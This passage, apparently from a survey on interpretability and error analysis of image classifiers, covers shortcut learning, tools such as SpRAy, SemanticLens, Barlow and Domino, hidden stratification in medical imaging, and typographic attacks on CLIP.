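SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the group had missed when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the group had added strips at the top and bottom of wide photographs by repeating the pixels along the edges. Aeroplane photographs often have clear sky at the edges, which made the strips smooth and blue. In one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps, much of the relevance lay on these strips.

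To confirm this, the group made the pictures square in other ways, such as cropping them, mirroring the scene at the edges, or filling the strips with a plain colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" on aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

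This shortcut was less serious than the horse tag. Most of the network's evidence still came from the aeroplane, and the tests measured changes in its score rather than how many aeroplanes it then missed. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might raise many false alarms with a camera pointed at an empty sky. They suggest changing the padding or the training data.

Borders can be informative even without padding. Brandon Carter and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), removed pixels from photographs step by step while keeping the classifier's confidence above 90%. For ImageNet classifiers, the remaining pixels were often at the border and showed nothing a person would recognise. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for an answer in pixels that look meaningless to people. New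 networks trained on such pixels alone also did well on the test set, so the patterns do predict the right answer in these data. However, a classifier that can answer from the border alone may still use the object when it is given the whole picture.

### Shortcuts in models that others build on

Many developers no longer train an image classifier from scratch. They start with a large model trained on unlabelled or captioned pictures, and train a small classifier on its activations. A shortcut in the large model can then spread to every classifier built on it.

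Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. In one experiment they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a public COVID-19 collection. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned from a large set of medical images. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease.

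It classified every X-ray from the older collection correctly. In the COVID-19 collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. Other X-rays in that collection probably had such text too, which would explain the false alarms.

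Kauffmann and colleagues point out that anyone who knew where each X-ray came from could have found the weakness by scoring the two collections separately. But that information may be missing, as it may be for other hidden subgroups in medical images. Their method found the weakness without it and also suggested a cause.

The researchers found milder problems in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, used a logo in the corner when it rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar. When the researchers inserted a logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in fish pictures and hardly at all to the fish. When the pictures all included people and were rebalanced across the kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for the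 classifier built on SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the one built on Barlow Twins.

Their most surprising case is a program that inspects factory products, which isn't a neural network. It compares each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of faultless products, and it missed only 4% of defects. The explanations showed that it was relying partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the program missed 26% of defects. PatchCore, a more sophisticated program based on a deep network, also lost some performance.

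### Searching a network for shortcuts by name

SpRAy groups heatmaps, and a person has to work out what each group means. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that describes individual neurons instead. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pieces of pictures that activate it most strongly. It feeds them to a model like CLIP, which represents pictures and words in the same space, and averages the results. A developer can then type "watermark" and get a list of the neurons that respond to watermarks.

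Dreyer and colleagues applied this to ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. For "ox", the relevant neurons included some for horns and rough fur, but also some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, since many of the ox pictures show farmers at work. They then generated pictures containing the last three but no ox. When only one of the three was present, the network's "ox" score separated these pictures from real ox pictures almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). With all three present, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

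The researchers checked 26 more ImageNet categories and found relevant neurons for background or misleading features in all of them, such as snow for "shovel". But they had decided which features counted as valid, and a relevant background feature doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. Even in the ox example, no single feature had much effect.

### Removing a shortcut

Switching off the neurons behind a shortcut may not stop a network from using it. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. The network used red skin and coloured plasters as evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. The network then performed slightly better on pictures without rulers, plasters or similar distractions, but it remained almost as sensitive to these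 features as before. When the researchers gave pictures a reddish tint, its accuracy on harmless lesions still fell by more than 20%.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers removed the affected pictures from the training data and pasted plasters and similar objects onto the remaining pictures at random, so that these objects no longer predicted the diagnosis. SemanticLens helped to find the affected pictures, but the repair only required knowing the shortcuts, which earlier studies had already reported.

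Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs on small image datasets with strong shortcuts. In one dataset, a network had to decide whether a face was smiling. Every picture had a watermark, which was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. The network got 94% right on held-back pictures with the same pattern, but 51.3%, about the same as guessing, on a test set where smiles and bold watermarks were unrelated.

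Two of the repairs don't use interpretation. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each combination of answer and shortcut (such as smiling faces with a faint watermark). Group DRO continues training the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations the network gets wrong.

Two others look for a direction **v** in the network's activations that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC replaces each activation **a** with

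$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$$

where **v** has length 1 and **z** is the average activation for pictures without the shortcut. Every picture then has the same value in that direction, so the later layers can't use it. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for responding to **v**.

The fifth repair, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses a second network to alter each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then checks the result. If the face still isn't smiling and only the watermark is bolder, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label.

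The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of answer and shortcut, in per cent, for five of the nine versions of the datasets:

| Task and shortcut | No repair | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
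| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer; colour of the slide | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, and Delzer and Bender conclude that repairs based on interpretation generally beat the others. The comparison somewhat favours those repairs. Bender co-invented CFKD, and CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut. The other methods had no such help. Reweighting works best with pictures the network hasn't trained on, but on most of the datasets it had only 32 pictures, all from the original training set, and the network usually classified them perfectly already. For the follicles, reweighting had 372 pictures and came within about one point of CFKD.

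All the repairs except CFKD require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut, and the figures in the table apply only if those labels are correct. Delzer and Bender also tried to get the labels from SpRAy, which gave usable ones for only five of the nine versions. Its labels were almost perfect when the shortcut was the brightness of the background, but it failed completely when the shortcut was gender. Ten of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, but SpRAy's group for them contained 30 pictures, of which only a fifth belonged there.

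Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew most of them by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same. Their datasets were harder for SpRAy than the horse pictures because the watermark varied in strength and the rare combinations had only ten pictures each. In the horse pictures, the tag was either present or absent, and a fifth of them had one.

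SpRAy sometimes grouped the pictures by other features. It separated out cancer slides with a black bar across them, and it sorted faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for slide colour and gender. But all the slides with black bars belonged to the same class, so the network may well have been using the bars as a second, unplanned shortcut. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds and did not test either.

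## Sorting the errors of ImageNet classifiers

Error analysis starts from a classifier's wrong answers, whereas the horse tag was a problem hidden among correct ones. Researchers have practised it mostly on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassifies about three in ten of its photographs of purses.

### Searching for features that go with failure

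*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a method that automates part of the search. In the example of the pencil addresses, a missing column hid the problem. Barlow fills in missing columns with the activations of a second network.

The second network is a robust model, which means that its developers trained it to keep giving the right answer when someone alters a picture slightly. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each picture *x*, while robust training lowers it on the worst picture *x*′ in the neighbourhood of *x*:

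$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\rho}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here ρ sets how far *x*′ may be from *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. Earlier studies found that people recognise the features of robust models more easily than those of ordinary ones. Barlow takes the features from the last layer before the output, which gives 2,048 numbers for each picture.

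It then takes one category at a time, such as all the pictures labelled "purse", and marks each picture as right or wrong according to the answer of the classifier under study. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about this mark. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about feature values, splits the pictures so that the mistakes collect in some branches. The trees ask at most three questions in a row, because people struggle to read longer ones. Two numbers describe each branch *C*:

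$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{mistakes in }C}{\text{pictures in }C}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{mistakes in }C}{\text{mistakes in the category}}$$

Barlow reports the branches in which both are high.

The classifier misclassified 30.9% of the purses. Among purses with a value below 0.364 for one feature, the error rate was 41.8%, and this branch contained 64.1% of the mistakes. The branch therefore holds about 47% of the purses (0.641 × 0.309 / 0.418), and the error rate on the others is about 21%, half as high.

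A person still has to work out what the feature is. Barlow shows the six photographs that activate it most, heatmaps of where the activation comes from in each one, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it even more. For the purses, all three suggested that the feature was the buckle. Singla and colleagues looked at a random selection of the branch's mistakes and saw no buckles.

The pattern was starker for baseballs. The error rate was 10.7% overall and 30.3% where the feature for stitching was weak. That branch held 97% of the mistakes, so the classifier was wrong on only about one in 200 of the other baseballs. (These are all pictures that the classifier had trained on. Singla and colleagues used them because ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per category and only 50 for validation.)

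Barlow doesn't examine the internals of the classifier that made the mistakes. Its features come from a separate robust model, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that these may describe the data better than they describe the classifier. Purses without buckles may also be softer, or photographed from further away, and the tree doesn't show which of these differences causes the errors. Erasing the buckle from some pictures would test whether its absence is the cause, much as erasing the source tag did for the horses.

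The researchers also tested whether people could use the results. They asked 312 crowd workers to describe 1,200 sets of feature pictures. The workers found most sets easy to describe but didn't always agree on what they showed. They rated one feature from pictures of scuba divers as easy, but their descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like".

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then spent an hour each with Barlow's output for two groups of pictures. All could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. One noticed that a feature involved in recognising seat belts seemed to respond to hair. Most wanted to collect more varied training pictures. But nobody checked the descriptions against new pictures or made the proposed fixes, so the study is evidence that engineers like the method, but not yet that it improves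 a classifier.

### Finding failing groups automatically

Barlow relies on features that each mean something on their own. Another approach uses a program to find groups of similar pictures, called slices, on which a model does badly. SpRAy similarly grouped heatmaps, but without regard to whether the model's answers were right.

*Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), works in three steps. First, a model such as CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, its list of coordinates in the space that pictures share with words. Second, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every picture belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of answers from the classifier. Fitting means choosing the groups that make this sum large:

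$$\sum_i \log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

For picture *i*, *z* is the embedding, *y* is the correct label, and *ŷ* is the classifier's answer. The index *j* runs over the groups, and γ controls how much labels and answers count compared with appearance.

Suppose a classifier misses a stop sign in the snow, and the picture could belong to either of two groups of equal size. In this invented example, the picture's embedding is twice as probable in group A as in group B. Misses make up 10% of group A and 60% of group B, and all the pictures have the same correct label. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the picture belongs to A with a probability of two thirds. With γ = 1, the weights are 2 × 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.6 for B, so it belongs to B with a probability of 75%. Raising γ groups more of the mistakes together, but at some point the pictures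 in a group no longer look alike.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common category, and picks the closest phrase from a long list. Without the subtraction, Domino might describe a group of stop signs in the snow as "stop sign".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model, each with a known weak group. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it suggested named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. Domino missed most of the groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like it could give developers a false sense of security.

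They also compared several sources of embeddings, including the classifier's own activations, which earlier methods had often used. On photographs, these activations did almost 15 percentage points worse than CLIP, measured by the share of the top ten pictures in a discovered group that belonged to the known one. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, suggests a likely reason. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, so its activations may no longer contain much of the difference between pencil and ink, even though that difference affects the errors.

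The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a shortcut, presumably because a network has to represent a cue to use it. A classifier's own activations are therefore most informative about shortcuts, the failures that accuracy is worst at revealing. But for shortcuts in photographs, the simpler method of sorting the pictures by correct label and the classifier's answer beat Domino's mixture model.

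### What people conclude from the groups

A group of failures helps a developer only if the developer describes it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). The researchers trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs and didn't plant any faults in it. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and, for each group, described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The groups came from Domino, a similar program called PlaneSpot, or a random draw of the network's mistakes.

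The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
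| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino beat random mistakes by a statistically significant margin. That margin may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used CLIP to find the new pictures and Domino also relies on CLIP.

Descriptions that fitted a group well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs search for similar pictures with many errors. A program can therefore pick out the few snowy stop signs that the network missed and leave out the many that it detected, which makes snow look like the cause of the errors when it isn't.

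The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Several said they would have liked to try their description on more pictures, an easy check that would have caught many of the wrong descriptions.

### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

In medicine, the group of cases a network gets wrong can be the one that matters most. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, usually treated by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the trapped air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no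 drain.

The radiologist then recorded for each pneumothorax in the test set whether there was a drain:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive reports that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

Four in five of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so those cases dominated the overall score. But patients with a drain are already being treated. The network did worst on patients without one, whose lives might depend on it detecting the condition.

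Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a category contains distinct unlabelled subgroups and a model does badly on some of them. It can happen even when the model doesn't rely on a shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

They also tried to find the drains automatically by clustering the network's activations for the pneumothorax cases. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the X-rays had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. The same method helped little on X-rays of bones and joints, where the subgroup the network did poorly on, degenerative joint disease, made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. This fits what Eyuboglu and colleagues later found, since drains were a shortcut and joint disease was hard to see and poorly labelled.

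Drains also help to explain a gap between men and women that earlier studies had reported. An audit by sex alone would find this gap but not the role of drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains were more common in one sex than in the other in two chest X-ray collections. In one collection, the detectors showed a clear gap on the original data, but the gap was no longer statistically significant on data in which the researchers had balanced the drains.

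### Tracing mistakes to parts of the network

The radiologist and Domino both worked without the network's parameters. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, grouped mistakes by the parameters behind them. For each misclassified picture, they calculated how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. They averaged these values over each filter, a set of weights that detects one pattern across the picture, to give the filter a score. They then compared each filter's score with its usual score on other pictures, and treated filters with unusually high scores as the suspected causes of the mistake.

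Pictures with similar suspects tended to involve the same confusion. In one group, the network had mistaken beagles for basset hounds and basset hounds for beagles. Leg length is one of the main differences between the breeds, but these photographs were either taken from a high angle or cut off the dogs' legs. Repairing the filters can't recover leg length from a picture that doesn't show the legs.

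Switching off the 30 or so most suspicious filters for each image corrected about 12% of ResNet-50's mistakes on the ImageNet validation set, more than switching off random filters did. This supports the claim that those filters contributed to the errors. It doesn't repair the network, though, because the filters differ from image to image and choosing them requires knowing the right answer.

### How many of the mistakes are real

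All these methods assume that the labels are correct. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that more than 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the true answer on all of those pictures and is therefore marked wrong on each. Wrong labels would account for about a fifth of its apparent mistakes if it scores 70% (5.8 out of 30), and more than half if it scores 90%. The more accurate the classifier, the more of its error analysis is about mistakes in the labels.

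Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had experts review the remaining mistakes of two of the best classifiers. Of 676 supposed mistakes, 298 were correct answers, ambiguous cases or faulty labels. But the experts judged 40% of the mistakes to be obvious. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures from these that a good classifier should almost always get right, but the best classifiers still got many of them wrong.

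Reviewing mistakes by hand takes too long to repeat for every new model. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a program does the sorting for 962 classifiers. It checks each mistake against a list of causes, starting with the most innocent, and stops at the first that fits:

| Cause | Label | Classifier's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping categories | African elephant | tusker |
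| Several objects in the picture | ox | barn |
| Very similar category | French horn | cornet |
| Main object has no category of its own | coral reef (with a butterflyfish) | rock beauty (a similar fish) |
| Untypical example | whistle | perfume |
| Object that often appears alongside | ski mask | ski |

The answers in the first two rows count as correct. Pictures with several objects explained up to 60% of a classifier's supposed mistakes. Confusion between very similar categories accounted for up to 88% of the real mistakes on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. Any mistake that fits none of the six causes is a severe, unexplained failure.

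Across hundreds of classifiers, the share of severe failures fell as accuracy rose, which counts in favour of plain accuracy as a measure. For man-made objects, the share fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 93%.

Accuracy is less trustworthy as an absolute figure than as a way to rank classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The order of the classifiers hardly changed, but the best one's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, so its error rate more than doubled, from 2.9% to 7.0%.

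Sorting a mistake under a cause also doesn't show that the cause produced it. Peychev and colleagues attribute a mistake to an associated object whenever the wrong answer and something in the picture often appear together in ImageNet. They don't test whether the classifier used that object, and they don't look for mistakes caused by a missing cue, such as the buckle. They compared the program with the experts on 378 real mistakes by one classifier. The two agreed well on similar categories, but the program was least reliable on shortcuts. The experts attributed 52 mistakes to associated objects, and the program gave the same cause for only seven of them.

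### Questions that every model gets wrong

When many different models miss the same question, the question may be hard or its official answer may be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve language models 3,076 multiple-choice questions from medical tests, and all twelve missed 107 of them. Chance can't explain this, because if each model answered 80% of the questions correctly and their errors were independent, the probability that all twelve would miss a given question would be 0.2¹², or about four in a billion.

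Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, checked the official answers and judged them wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. By comparison, it objected to the answers for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Unanimous failure therefore seems to be a good sign of a faulty answer key. However, Claude is also a language model, and if it shares a misconception with the other twelve models, it will report a correct answer as faulty. Reliably telling faulty answers from shared misconceptions requires a doctor, just as sorting the ImageNet errors required experts.

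### Easy questions for current models

One way to avoid doubtful labels is to ask questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, does this with 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

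The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Still, the drop means that many of the failures are intermittent. An error analysis based on one answer per question would miss some of them and mistake others for permanent gaps in ability.

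Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Sorting them was easy, because Kelly and colleagues had written each question to test one skill and recorded which. The 73% depends on how many visual questions the test contains and on how the team chose its questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the test over-represents whatever those models were bad at.

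*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids the second problem. Its 2,876 visual questions had to be easy for people, regardless of how models performed on them, and its creators removed ambiguous questions and checked the answers. Current models still showed consistent weaknesses, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the result from *Humanity's First Exam*.

Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Perhaps a model has already lost the colour of the letter by the time it starts to reason, or perhaps the colour is still in its activations but the model doesn't use it. The model's answers alone don't show which is true. A probe trained to read the colour from the activations could at least show whether the information is there, but training one requires access to the model's internals.

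## Attacks on image models predicted from their internal features

Error analysis can't start until a model has made errors. Interpretation might predict them beforehand, though Lee and colleagues gave only a hypothetical example. Two overlapping groups of researchers had already tried something similar with image models. They looked at what a model's neurons respond to, used that to predict what might fool it, and tested the predictions on photographs.

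### Drawing what a network responds to

Feature visualisation adjusts a picture while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. A researcher chooses a target, such as high activity in one neuron, and a program repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that bring the network closer to that target. The result is an artificial, often strange picture of what the neuron responds to.

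Networks rarely use a neuron on its own, so Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew patterns of activity across many neurons instead. If **v** is the pattern they want to draw and **h** is the activity that the current picture produces, their program makes this quantity large:

$$\frac{(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})^{n+1}}{(\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|)^{n}}$$

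This is the dot product **h**·**v** multiplied *n* times by the cosine of the angle between **h** and **v**. Suppose there are two neurons and the target is activity in the first one only, **v** = (1, 0). One picture produces the activity (3, 4) and another produces (2.5, 0). The dot product is higher for the first picture, 3 versus 2.5, although most of that picture's activity is in the second neuron. With *n* = 1, the second picture scores higher, 2.5 versus 1.8.

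### A map of one network's activity

Carter's group studied InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. Each of its layers applies the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches of a picture, so one photograph produces hundreds of activity patterns per layer. To make an activation atlas, the group ran a million training photographs through the network and kept the pattern from one random patch per photograph. A program called UMAP then placed the patterns on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The group laid a grid over the map, averaged the patterns in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw each average as an image.

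They also estimated which categories each cell supports. For one pattern **h** and a category *c*, the estimate is

$$\mathbf{h}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,\text{logit}_c$$

The logit is the network's raw score for the category, before it becomes a probability. The formula multiplies each neuron's activity by the rate at which the score rises with that activity, and adds up the results. This is only a rough approximation in the middle layers, because the later layers are nonlinear.

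On the map of one middle layer, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then to feet on various kinds of ground, then to sand and open water. Lettering, people and fruit are on the other side. Separate areas for windows, cranes and water count towards "fireboat", though the windows count more strongly towards "streetcar" than towards "fireboat".

An atlas shows only patterns that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide a rare pattern among common ones. The layout also changes with the settings of the mapping program, which makes it hard to compare the atlases of two slightly different networks.

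### A baseball on a grey whale

The useful step was to compare two similar categories. The group arranged the cells by how much more they support one category than the other, which puts the cells that best distinguish the two at the edges. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the last layer, this detector supported "baseball" more than it supported any other kind of ball.

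This led to the prediction that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network more likely to label it a shark, which would be hard to guess from photographs of sharks. When the group pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

They found other pairs in the same way. A detector for steam locomotives also seemed to help the network recognise a scuba diver's metal air tank, so they added a picture resembling that detector's icon to a photograph of a snorkeller. Noodles counted towards "wok" and against "frying pan", although the effect was weaker. The researchers suspect that the training set has more woks with noodles in them. In that case the noodles are an ordinary shortcut, which someone could have spotted by looking through the photographs, but Bob's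 method of inspecting the training data would be unlikely to reveal baseballs in the shark photographs.

To see how often this works, the researchers tried ten pasted pictures, each on 1,000 training photographs of the category under attack. The classification changed to the intended category for about two in five photographs, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each. They also compared each attack with a patch of random noise, to check that the pasted picture wasn't just covering up the object in the photograph.

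A success rate of two in five is impressive for a guess made by looking at a map, but Carter and colleagues say that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to fool a network, work far more reliably. They tested only one network, and some promising icons had no effect. They also expected that a systematic search would need a different method, and other researchers have since automated it. The results confirm the prediction about the label but don't quite confirm the explanation. To test the explanation, someone would have to switch off the shared detector and see whether the baseball still changes the label.

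### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

CLIP has a stranger kind of shared detector. One half of CLIP processes pictures and the other processes text, and training on 400 million captioned pictures made the two halves produce matching outputs for a picture and its caption. A user can make a classifier by supplying category names, and CLIP chooses the one that best fits the picture. According to *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, this method correctly classifies 76.2% of ImageNet without using ImageNet's training photographs, which is about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50.

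In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the half of CLIP that processes pictures, using feature visualisation and looking at which real pictures activated each neuron most. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider". A neuron for people in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. In a sample of 50 neurons from the same late layer of CLIP, the group could interpret 38. Nine others responded to several unrelated things, and the group could not make sense of the remaining three.

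It is fairly easy to see how such neurons could cause trouble. Goh and colleagues approximate CLIP's score for a picture and a category name as

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}^{\top}W\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where **x**<sub>img</sub> is the activity of the picture neurons, **x**<sub>text</sub> represents the name, and *W* is a matrix of weights. Once the name is fixed, *W***x**<sub>text</sub> is just a list with one weight per neuron, so the top line is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity.

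A simplified example has only two neurons, one for fruit and one for electronics, and ignores the scaling in the bottom line. The name "Granny Smith" has a weight of 1 on fruit, and "iPod" has a weight of 1 on electronics. A photograph of an apple activates the fruit neuron at 3 and the electronics neuron at 0, so "Granny Smith" wins by 3 to 0. If sticking the word "iPod" on the apple raises the electronics neuron to 5, "iPod" wins by 5 to 3. The scores would be the same if a real iPod had raised the electronics neuron to 5.

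### A paper label on an apple

This led Goh and colleagues to test whether handwriting alone could fool the model, which they called a typographic attack. They stuck paper labels with the wrong names on household objects, including an apple labelled "iPod", and CLIP often gave the name on the label instead of the object's. Gizmodo reported that CLIP classified the labelled apple as an iPod with more confidence than it had identified the plain apple.

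AutoGluon repeated the test on OpenAI's two photographs, with six category names to choose from. Its version was almost as confident about the wrong answer as about the right one:

| Photograph | "Granny Smith" | "iPod" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain apple | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Apple with the label "iPod" | 2.4% | 97.6% |

The idea for the attacks came only partly from the neurons. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks as a research direction after the group discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. Anyone who noticed this from the model's answers could have thought of putting a label on an apple without studying the neurons.

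For a larger test, the group printed a piece of text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures and counted how often the top answer became the category they wanted. Here a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activity gave the answers, and it had classified 74.2% of pictures correctly before the attacks. They had two sources of attack text. Some came from looking through the neurons for unusual sensitivity to words. The rest came from trying out the names of ImageNet's own categories, without any interpretation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results:

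| Text on the picture | Intended wrong answer | Success | How the group found the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | neurons |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | neurons |

The word "iPod" also came from the search through category names, so the most famous example of a failure predicted from neurons used a word that the neurons didn't supply. That search couldn't have produced "trash", "meow" or the dollar signs, because they aren't category names. The dollar signs came from a neuron that responds to piggy banks and to words like "price" and "cheap".

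Testing a longer list of words might have found some of these attacks without examining the model's internal features. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) ranked 579 attack texts by how often each one fooled OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. But this kind of test would find "meow" only if someone thought to include it in the list.

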